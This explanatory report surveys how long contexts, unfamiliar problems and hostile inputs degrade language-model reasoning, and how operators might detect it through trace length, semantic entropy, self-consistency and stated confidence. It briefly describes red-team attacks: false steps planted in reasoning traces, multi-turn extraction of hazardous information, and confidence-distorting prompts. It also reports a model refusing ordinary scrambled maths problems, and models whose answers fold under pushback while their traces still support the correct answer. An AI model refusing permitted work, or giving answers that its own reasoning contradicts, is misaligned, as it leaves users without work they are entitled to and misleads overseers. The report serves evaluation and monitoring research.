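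A trace much shorter than the task requires is therefore a plausible sign of trouble, but the size of the reduction is a poor measure of lost accuracy. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Flash lost less than one point of accuracy when an unrelated exchange came first, although it cut its reasoning by 74%, the largest reduction that Rodionov and colleagues found. On the same questions after the Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b cut its reasoning by 66% and its accuracy fell from 78% to 58%. An alarm based on the size of the reduction would have rated the Gemini case as the more serious one.

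The operator also needs to know how long the reasoning should be, since easy problems have short traces too. The operator could run a sample of problems both alone and in their full context and compare the token counts. Neither study measured the hit rate or false-alarm rate of such a test.

### Depth of inference

A long input can also hold a problem that takes many steps to solve. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, built 2,400 logic problems in Prolog, a programming language made of facts and if-then rules. The model has to decide whether a statement can be proved from the given facts and rules. Depth, the number of rules in the longest chain of the proof, runs from 0 to 22, and the deepest problems have a median length of 62,000 tokens. Half of the statements are provable, so guessing scores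 50%.

All eight models were almost perfect on shallow problems, and most were close to chance beyond depth 10. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate up to depth 12, but declined sharply between depths 14 and 16 and was near chance at depth 22. All the problems fit easily within the models' context windows, and an ordinary Prolog interpreter solves the largest in half a second. Newer models had overtaken both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 by autumn 2026.

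Length and depth rise together in this test, with a correlation of 0.97. To separate them, Al-Negheimish and colleagues wrote new problems in which statements of different depths refer to the same text of about 2,600 tokens, and gave them to four open models. At depth 0, where the model only has to look up one fact, average accuracy was 99% with a text of 133 tokens and 86% with the long text. At depth 10, accuracy with the long text was 68%. Of the 31 points lost, about 14 came with the longer text and 17 with the deeper inference. But the facts and rules in the long text all look alike, so the 14 points may reflect competition from similar statements as well as length.

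*LongCoT*, another benchmark, separates the effects of long inputs from those of long reasoning. Its 2,500 problems have short inputs but require tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens of reasoning, so failures on them can't come from input length.

As the Prolog problems got deeper, several models increasingly answered that the statement was unprovable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrongly rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements. An operator could spot this drift towards one answer from the outputs alone, but would need some idea of the right proportion of answers. Correct answers often rested on unsound reasoning too. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements at that depth, but the summary of its reasoning named the missing fact in only 34 of those cases.

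The Qwen3.5 models' traces instead kept growing with depth until they used up their token allowance without an answer. A simple check for unfinished answers would catch this failure, which an alarm for short reasoning would miss.

### Building on earlier replies

Laban and Hayashi found that models performed 39% worse on tasks whose instructions arrived over several turns. This loss seems to come largely from the models' own earlier replies. A model that answers before it has all the details must make assumptions, and it then relies on them too heavily when later details contradict them.

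A conversation without such assumptions does less harm. Rodionov and colleagues also placed each olympiad problem after one unrelated, completed exchange. The five models lost between 0.3 and 7.5 points, and Kimi K2 Thinking reasoned slightly longer than it did on the problem alone. The comparison with Laban and Hayashi is rough, because they used different tasks and older models. Şenol's smaller experiment on GPT-4o-mini isolates the effect better, because it changed only whether the model's own replies were present, and accuracy fell.

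An earlier wrong reply may also act like the rival statements in the river test. If the assistant wrongly wrote that warehouse C received the 40 crates, the context now contains both the user's report and a statement that contradicts it. Each later total based on the mistake adds another rival statement. Trace length may not reveal the error, because a model can reason at full length from a wrong figure.

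### Failures in long agent tasks

Agents, which work through a task by calling software tools, fill their own context with what they read. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested seven models on 15 office-style tasks involving email, spreadsheets, online shops and databases. The instructions stayed the same while the material an agent had to read increased from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, the success rates of two models from late 2025 fell sharply, from 96% to 34% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 72% to 39% for GPT-5.2.

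Four kinds of failure became more common as the context grew:

- Agents failed to combine evidence from several sources. One had to compile an exam timetable from course announcements and emails, and ignored the emails.
- They forgot explicit instructions. One wrote its results under new column names after the user had told it to keep the existing ones.
- They stopped exploring too early. One read the first 100 products in a shop that had more than 200, found no match and ended the task.
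- They altered facts they had already found. One correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later recorded it as 2.46.

In the third kind, which resembles the shortened traces, the number of tool calls levelled off once the material reached about 96,000 tokens, although there was more to read. An operator who knows roughly how many records a task involves can check whether the agent opened them all without having to judge its reasoning.

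These falls in success rate reflect other effects as well as degraded reasoning. Claude's runs at the 128,000-token setting averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its context window, so the software had to cut earlier text that the agent might still have needed. GPT-5.2's runs averaged 141,000 tokens in a window of 400,000, so its decline is better evidence of degraded reasoning. But larger environments can contain more items to process, and a task counts as failed if any part is wrong. Even if its reasoning never got worse, an agent that handles each item correctly 99% of the time would complete 90% of tasks with 10 items and only 37% of tasks with 100.

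When Zeng and colleagues let GPT-5.2 write code that called the tools and returned only the final result, less text entered the context, and the model's success rate at 128,000 tokens rose from 39% to 49%. The code also handled tasks such as going through every page of a shop's catalogue, so the gain may come partly from more thorough exploration.

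## What do unfamiliar and hostile inputs do to reasoning?

A model can also fail on a two-sentence question because the question differs from those in its training data or because someone wrote it to mislead the model.

### Making a problem unfamiliar

Since researchers usually can't see what a model was trained on, they take a familiar type of problem and change it. The mildest change is to use new numbers or wording but keep the same solution method. Researchers can also change the structure, such as by adding aunts and cousins to a puzzle about siblings, or increase the depth, as in the Prolog problems. Extra structure and depth usually make a problem harder, so a drop in accuracy may have little to do with unfamiliarity. New numbers allow a fairer comparison, provided the arithmetic stays easy.

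*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison with an elementary-school puzzle. Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is 7, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, regardless of how many brothers she has. The team wrote four versions with different small numbers and tested every model on each version at least 30 times per prompt type.

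The June 2023 version of GPT-4 was almost always right when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost always wrong when she had 1 brother and 4 sisters. Its 48% average over the four versions of the puzzle doesn't show this split. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%, with similar swings, while most other models stayed below 40% and some never gave a correct answer. The puzzle versions also differ in whether the brothers or the sisters come first, so word order may have contributed to the swings, though it doesn't make the puzzle harder.

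To rule out the possibility that the models were failing at reading or addition, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the puzzle's first sentence and changed the question. One control asked how many girls there were in total, and the answer was again M + 1. Models that had scored near zero on the original puzzle did well on the controls, and the large swings in their scores mostly disappeared.

Some models may have scored high because the puzzle was in their training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released a month after the puzzle became public, solved nearly every version of it but did badly on a close variant with both Alice and her brother Bob. The team then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the original puzzle. Its score rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions but stayed low on the Alice-and-Bob variant. This is their clearest evidence that distribution shift affects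 performance, because they knew what they had added to the model's training.

Reasoning models did better but were still uneven. On a version about friends instead of siblings, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59%, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a collection of much harder problems. A smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends puzzle. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% across this puzzle and two harder ones, and their scores fluctuated only weakly. All these models date from January 2025 or earlier, and Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their problems lack variety. The study is good evidence that models with high benchmark scores can fail on easy problems, but not that current models fail on this one.

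The wrong answers were hard to spot because they often came with a plausible explanation in a confident tone. On the versions that a model usually failed, its most common answer was wrong, so taking the majority answer from several attempts would not have helped.

Newer models also lose accuracy when the presentation of a problem changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition mathematics problems in 14 ways, for example by reversing the order of the words or writing the text in a zigzag across a grid. They kept the mathematics intact and told the model how to recover the original text. Average accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-5.4, 10% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 55% for OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, a small open model. Some of the loss comes from decoding the text, not from reasoning about the mathematics. Gemini scored 98% when the lines ran alternately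 left to right and right to left, but 65% when the text ran down and up the columns. The models also had to decode and solve each problem within 32,000 tokens, which may have cut off some longer attempts.

Claude Opus 4.6 lost 42% in the same test, mostly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. Under a functional standard the model was impaired, since it didn't do the task, but a refusal is easy to detect and is not a sign of worse reasoning.

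### Answers that flip while the average stays level

A change in the input can alter many of a model's answers without changing its average score. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, first on their own and then with a page of irrelevant text before each one. It scores 80 both times, but 10 answers change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right.

| | Right with the text | Wrong with the text | Total |
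|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the text | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Wrong without the text | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The paired difference D is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, although 20 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An operator who asks each question only once gets the same number of errors as before. The changes matter more to someone who checked the answers to short questions and then relied on getting the same answers in a longer conversation, where 10 of the 80 correct answers would now be wrong. They also matter to an agent whose later steps depend on one particular answer.

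Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, measured such changes in eight models. They put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before questions from four benchmarks. They ran each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, spread over ten different texts. Let Δᵢ be the change in the share of correct answers to question i. The average change is the mean of Δᵢ, and the instability is the mean of |Δᵢ|. A third measure, worst-tail degradation, is the average loss on the tenth of questions with the largest losses. In the example above, the average change is 0, the instability is 20%, and the worst-tail degradation is 100%.

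Chance alone produces some instability. If a model gets a question right half the time, its accuracy will typically differ by about 13 percentage points between two batches of 20 runs under identical conditions. Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect by resampling the runs that had no added text, and subtracted it from their results.

| Model and test | Accuracy without the text | Average change | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
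|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

(MMLU-Pro covers many academic subjects and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The last three columns are in percentage points.)

GPT-5.5 was the steadiest of the models tested without reasoning, and its average moved by less than one point on each of the four benchmarks. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average rose 8.5 points on GPQA, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell 5.9 on a test of factual questions. These models ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. A little reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability, but raising the effort from medium to high did not further reduce the loss on the worst tenth. The stable averages are therefore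 consistent with the losses that Rodionov and colleagues found with longer texts, harder problems and models that reason at length.

An operator can't easily predict which answers will flip. On MMLU-Pro, the changes in one model were uncorrelated with those in another, and answers to questions that the judges found ambiguous were no more likely to change. The best predictor was how inconsistently the model answered a question without the text, but the correlation was modest (a rank correlation of 0.21), and inconsistency did not predict whether the answer would get better or worse. Even ten tokens of made-up words flipped some answers, so keeping inputs short reduces the problem without removing it.

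### When someone corrupts the reasoning trace

Unlike the irrelevant text in those tests, adversarial inputs may contain false statements planted to mislead the model. These statements can end up in its reasoning trace, for instance through a tool's output. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested how well models recover from this. They took correct traces from nine open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, cut each trace at one of five points, changed it and let the same model continue.

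Of the seven changes, the two harmless ones were a correct step written by another model and a rewording of the whole trace so far. Two others added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The three hostile ones inserted a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the opening of an unrelated line of thought. The team sampled eight continuations each time and counted a recovery when at least five reached the right answer.

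Most models recovered almost every time, though less often when the change came early in the trace. The two strongest models still recovered more than 99% of the time after up to five wrong steps separated by their own reasoning. Recovery depended mainly on which model continued the trace. QwQ-32B recovered in 97% of cases when it continued a trace from the smallest model, which recovered in only 65% of cases on its own.

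These rates are probably higher than they would be for a model's own mistakes. von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved, and the inserted text often looked out of place. In one example, a model responded "Wait" to a correct step written by another model, checked it and then accepted it. It may have been reacting to the unfamiliar style. A model's own mistakes are written in its usual style, so they may not prompt this kind of check.

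A classifier labelled 15% of sentences in untouched traces as expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". The share rose sharply after an insertion, most of all after noise or hostile text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. Traces that reached the right answer contained slightly more doubt than those that didn't.

Rewording had the opposite effect. It lowered the share of sentences expressing doubt to about 7%, and the model continued in the same assured style. Accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change, including the hostile ones. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models recover. However, rewording changed the whole trace up to that point, while the other methods changed only one step, so the missing doubt may not be the only cause of the drop in accuracy. The researchers also tested the idea directly by adding the word "Wait"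 after each change. On logic problems, this raised the recovery rate by 7 to 21 percentage points after an unrelated line of thought, but by less than one point after a wrong step. Prompting doubt apparently helped models return to the subject more than it helped them find errors.

Recovery usually made the reasoning longer. A Wikipedia paragraph lengthened the trace by 53% to 665%, depending on the model. A wrong step added only 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models. The ninth, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, produced several times as much text after every kind of change, including the harmless ones. Rewording shortened the traces of seven models by 22% to 62% but more than tripled those of the other two. An operator would therefore need a separate baseline for each model to interpret a change in length.

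### Pressure over many turns

A user can also pressure a model by repeatedly disputing a correct answer. *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) compared nine reasoning models with GPT-4o under this pressure. Eight of them kept to their correct answers more consistently than GPT-4o did, by a small to moderate margin of 0.12 to 0.40 standard deviations.

When a reasoning model gives in to pushback, its trace may not show why. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) examines cases where a correct answer turned wrong after sustained pushback. In about half of them, the trace still supported the correct answer. With reasoning switched off, the share was 11% to 15%. The mismatch was common in Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b but rare in Gemma 4 31B. Someone reading the trace could notice the contradiction, but the answers alone would show only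 a change of mind, which is appropriate when the user is right. Acting on the mismatch is not straightforward, since a simple defence based on the trace made matters worse.

Pressure can also lead a model to keep repeating a bad answer. In *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better*, Kasu, Lukas and Poppi ran 450 conversations, averaging 15 turns, in which one model tried to extract hazardous information from three small reasoning models. In some conversations, the target produced an unsafe output early and repeated it to the end, although its trace identified the violation. This is similar to a committed failure, in which a model settles early on a wrong path and follows it with little sign of doubt. Kasu and colleagues warn that scoring only the last turn can miss such failures, so they labelled the trace and the output separately at every turn. Their results concern unsafe outputs, not reasoning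 errors, and may not apply to larger models.

There is evidence that models behave similarly with wrong answers, even when the user isn't hostile. *Pigeonholing* (2026) describes models that keep proposing the same failed solution after a user suggests a wrong answer or leaves an earlier mistake uncorrected. In most of its tests, accuracy fell steadily as these turns accumulated. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer 39% of the time after a wrong turn and 6% of the time after a correct one. Some of that gap may arise because certain conversations are harder throughout. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) examined the causes more directly by having GPT-4o judge why conversations ended in a wrong answer, and attributed more than 70% to 90% of them to the model's earlier replies. That figure depends on the accuracy of GPT-4o's judgement.

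### What the stresses look like from outside

No single change in the length or tone of the reasoning marks all three stresses.

| Stress | Input | Length of the reasoning | Other visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Irrelevant text before a hard problem | Usually shorter | Fewer checks after the first answer |
| Distribution shift | Deeper logic problems | Longer in some models, up to the token limit | Unfinished answers |
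| Distribution shift | New numbers in a simple puzzle | No established change | Often none, with a confident explanation |
| Adversarial load | Wrong or unrelated text in the trace | Usually longer | A burst of doubt |
| Adversarial load | Repeated pushback | No established change | A trace that contradicts the answer, or a repeated bad output |

Long traces and expressions of doubt are poor signs of a wrong answer because they often accompany a successful recovery. Suppose someone inserts a false statement into 1,000 traces, and the model expresses doubt each time but still reaches the right answer 970 times. Flagging every trace that expresses doubt would catch all 30 errors but also flag 970 correct answers, a precision of 3%. It would still be useful for finding corrupted traces, since every flagged trace contained a false statement.

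The flipped answers and the failures on the sibling puzzle are harder to detect, because a single wrong answer may look like a correct one. An operator could find them by asking the same question with and without the extra text, or by changing the numbers in a problem whose solution is known. Repetition is also an ambiguous sign, because a model that is right should repeat its answer every time a user disputes it.

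## What do repeated answers and stated confidence reveal?

Someone who can see only a model's outputs can check for errors by repeating a question, rewording it or asking how confident the model is in its answer. Repeating and rewording work only if wrong answers vary more than right ones, and asking about confidence works only if the model reports lower confidence when it is wrong.

### Agreement among repeated answers

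A language model normally draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same question can lead to different reasoning and a different answer. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always repeats itself, so agreement among its answers carries almost no information.

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that samples several reasoning traces per question and keeps the most common final answer. With 40 traces per question, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The idea is that different valid ways of solving a problem lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. The team also found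 that agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer, rose with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty.

Agreement is easy to compute for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but with free text someone must first decide which answers mean the same thing. Agreement also doesn't measure how the remaining answers split. If seven of ten answers match, agreement is 70% whether the other three are identical or all different.

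### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy deals with both problems. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) develops the method from a 2023 paper led by co-author Lorenz Kuhn. The method is meant to detect confabulations, which the 2024 paper defines as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked which protein variant the cancer drug sotorasib targets may answer correctly on one attempt and name the wrong variant on the next.

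The method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of group i.

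The original version calculates pᵢ from token probabilities. A discrete version, which needs only the model's answers, uses the share of answers in each group and performed about as well.

Suppose an operator asks the warehouse assistant ten times for the stock of a part, and it answers 120 seven times, 80 twice and 160 once. The entropy of these answers is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats, the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms.

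| Sizes of the groups | Agreement | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 7, 3 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 |
| Ten different answers | 10% | 2.30 |

The score applies to the question as a whole, so a user who received the answer 160 and one who received 120 would both see 0.80. An operator should therefore also check which group the delivered answer falls into.

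Farquhar and colleagues tested models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, search queries and arithmetic word problems. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had a ROC AUC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording. Those models are now several generations old. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* covers newer but even smaller models. With Llama 3.2 3B, the ROC AUC was 0.88 on trivia and 0.69 on medical questions.

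Some false alarms come from the grouping step. When asked when a television service was launched, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave the exact date and sometimes only the year. The answers were compatible, but the method grouped them separately and flagged a confabulation. Questions with several valid answers can cause the same problem. Long answers need extra steps because two versions may mention different facts. For biographies written by GPT-4, the team split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy of the answers to those questions.

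### Errors that repeat

If all ten answers are the same, they form one group with a probability of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, whether the answers are right or wrong. Repetition measures only how much a model's answers vary, so it can't detect an error the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues say their method isn't meant to catch consistent errors, including systematic failures of reasoning.

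In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested error detectors separately on self-consistent errors and on errors that varied between samples. They called an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's original wrong answer. The tests used trivia and science questions and four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Semantic entropy had a ROC AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on varying errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

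The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since errors that never vary have about the lowest possible entropy and correct answers cannot have much less. The frequency of these errors is more informative. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors and a larger one makes 60, with 40 self-consistent errors in each case. A detector based on disagreement could catch at most 60% of the small model's errors and 33% of the larger one's. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, and the questions mostly tested recall, so the trend may not hold for reasoning errors in the best current models. Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and some of the errors they counted as self-consistent might have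 varied at a higher temperature.

Degraded reasoning can easily produce consistent errors, because the same stress affects every sample. In the warehouse ledger, all ten answers would come from a conversation in which the assistant had already credited the 40 crates to warehouse C, so they could all agree on a total for B that is 40 too low. Repeated sampling would also miss a committed failure if the model followed the same wrong reasoning each time. The most common answer to the sibling puzzle was also often wrong.

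An operator could reduce the problem by asking some of the questions in a new context that contains the user's messages but not the assistant's replies. If the total for B then rises by 40, the earlier replies are a likely cause of the difference. This is a reasonable check because GPT-4o-mini solved more problems in Şenol's experiment when its own replies were left out of the context, but the experiment did not measure how often the comparison would raise a false alarm.

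### Rewording the question

Repeating a question changes only the random choices made while answering it. Rewording also changes the input, so it can reveal an answer that is stable under one phrasing but not under others. Suppose an operator writes five versions of a question and asks each one twice. The two answers to each version agree, but the answer is 60 for three versions and 20 for the other two. The entropy of the answers is 0 within each version and 0.67 nats across all ten.

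*Semantic Reformulation Entropy for Robust Hallucination Detection in QA Tasks* (2025) tests a detector that adds rewording to semantic entropy. Its ROC AUC reached 0.887 on general-knowledge and trivia questions asked without a supporting text, about 4% better than the best rival method. Most of the improvement came from a better way of grouping the answers, and only a modest part came from rewording. The detector did much worse when the model had a passage to read. The paper attributes this to the rarity of errors in that setting, but rare errors make a ROC AUC less precise and don't in themselves lower it. The weaker result matters for long contexts, where the model also has to find its answer in a text.

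A detector can also combine rewording with other signals. *BEACON* (2026) uses 31 features, including stability across rewordings and semantic entropy. On its own benchmark, the combination had a ROC AUC of 0.825 in its best run, while semantic entropy alone had 0.595. Using the best run somewhat favours the combination, and the comparison does not show how much rewording contributed.

A reworded question must keep its meaning, because otherwise the answers should differ. Even then, a changed answer is evidence of degradation only once the operator knows how sensitive the model normally is to wording. Kim and colleagues found that wording had large effects on short inputs, and a page of irrelevant text can also change answers. Rewording only the latest question leaves the rest of the conversation unchanged, so the 40 crates could still be missing in every version.

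### Confidence stated as a number

Asking the model how confident it is requires only one answer per question. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration does not guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence has a ROC AUC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

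ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts the models could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The team used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given at 90% confidence adds 0.81 to the sum, while one given at 30% adds 0.09. Lower scores are better.

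Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the score of a human volunteer (0.105) who had internet access and one minute per question. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367. It usually stated a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%, and was badly overconfident on the spatial and book questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident on all four types of question.

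Five models had Brier scores worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and always stating 25% confidence. Such a score doesn't necessarily show poor calibration, because the Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination. ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat it as a sign of poor calibration, but a perfectly calibrated model that always states 70% would score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored above 0.25, which no perfectly calibrated model can do, so its result does show miscalibration. All the questions were short, so good calibration here may not carry over to the hundredth turn of a conversation.

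Stated confidence is often much less reliable in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models of three to nine billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. Their stated confidence varied so little that no threshold could separate wrong answers from right ones.

Developers can train models to state their confidence more accurately. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalized it for confident errors. Afterward, the model expressed low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong, and its reasoning accuracy did not fall. Operators who can only query a model depend on its developer to do this training.

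### Confidence as a sign of commitment

Stated confidence may reflect how firmly a model will stand by an answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this on eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking, using four benchmarks that ranged from factual questions to very hard expert ones. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to reply "I don't know".

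Stated confidence predicted correctness with a ROC AUC of 0.51 to 0.77. It predicted the model's later choice better, with an AUC 0.16 higher on average, and this gap was about as large in reasoning models as in the others. Gemma 4 31B, a non-reasoning model, stated 100% confidence for more than 98% of its MMLU-Pro answers.

The gap alone proves little, because if a model withholds every answer whose confidence falls below some threshold, its confidence will predict that choice very well even if it is an honest but noisy estimate of correctness. For the four non-reasoning models, Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted whether the model would withhold its answer, with a median ROC AUC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, at 0.49. This supports the view that stated confidence contains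 something other than evidence about the answer. The case is weaker for reasoning models, because the token probabilities at the final answer capture little of the uncertainty in a long reasoning trace.

High stated confidence therefore gives an operator limited reassurance about an answer the model has already committed to. Giving models the option to withhold an answer is still somewhat useful, because all eight models chose that option more often after wrong answers than after right ones.

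Hostile prompts can distort stated confidence too. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, lowered models' average confidence by up to 30% and often changed the models' answers. The researchers designed the attacks to reduce confidence, which would mainly cause false alarms. An attacker who wants to hide an error would need to keep confidence high, and the results do not show how easy that is. They tested only GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, all far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

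### Combining the signals, and the cost

Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. With a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the model has to process a million tokens of input, unless the provider stores and reuses the work done on the shared part. Semantic entropy also requires grouping the answers by meaning. The method compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, checking whether each implies the other, so ten identical answers require 18 judgements and ten different ones up to 90. Wang, Wei and colleagues found that 5 or 10 samples gave most of the gain in accuracy, but with reasoning models even a few samples take a lot of computation because each one includes a full reasoning trace.

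In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) measured how much extra answers improve uncertainty estimates. They gave 17 tasks to three open reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and asked for a confidence score with each answer. Their combined signal averages two numbers, the agreement among the answers and the mean confidence of the answers in the majority. The table shows ROC AUC.

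| Signal | Answers | Mathematics | Science and engineering | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining agreement and stated confidence across two answers worked better than using either signal alone across eight. This is plausible because agreement between two answers can only be 50% or 100%, so it can't rank the many questions on which both answers agree, whereas stated confidence can.

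Some results differ from the averages. On 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, with two answers per problem, agreement had a ROC AUC of 0.83 and stated confidence had 0.67, although these estimates are imprecise because there were so few problems. On law questions, stated confidence stayed below 0.60 even with eight answers. Del and colleagues also compared six ways of asking for confidence. Having the model reread its trace for hedging and other signs of certainty did worst in all three areas, 2 to 6 percentage points below simply asking for a number.

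A score that combines agreement and stated confidence can still miss an error that the assistant repeats confidently. If the assistant gives the same wrong total twice at 95% confidence, agreement is 1 and the combined score is 0.975, so the answer would rank among the safest. Consistency scores can also miss a collapse during a long conversation if the assistant keeps repeating the same wrong answer.

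## What do token probabilities reveal?

Token probabilities may reveal an error that the model repeats confidently, because they show at each step how likely it was to write something else. They also come from a single answer, so the operator doesn't have to generate repeated samples.

### Entropy and margin

Entropy and margin are two simple measures of how uncertain a model is about its next token. Entropy is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. Semantic entropy uses the same formula, but with the probabilities of groups of answers. The margin is the gap between the two highest token probabilities. If only three tokens are possible and their probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is −(0.90 ln 0.90 + 2 × 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.39 nats and the margin is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85.

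| Probabilities of the next token | Entropy (nats) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 1.08 | 0.05 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |

The measures can rank cases differently. The most uncertain case in the table is the even split between two tokens by margin, but the three-way split by entropy.

Neither measure separates doubt about facts from doubt about wording. An even split between "so" and "therefore" gives the same values as one between 120 and 80. A wrong number can also have a probability close to 1, for instance when the model copies it from one of its earlier replies.

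A trace may contain thousands of tokens, and a detector has to reduce their values to a few scores. An average can hide a short burst of uncertainty. If ten tokens in a trace of 1,000 have an entropy of 1.08 nats and the rest have 0.05, the mean is only 0.06 nats. The maximum would show the burst, but it tends to be higher in longer traces because they have more tokens.

### Committed failure and persistent uncertainty

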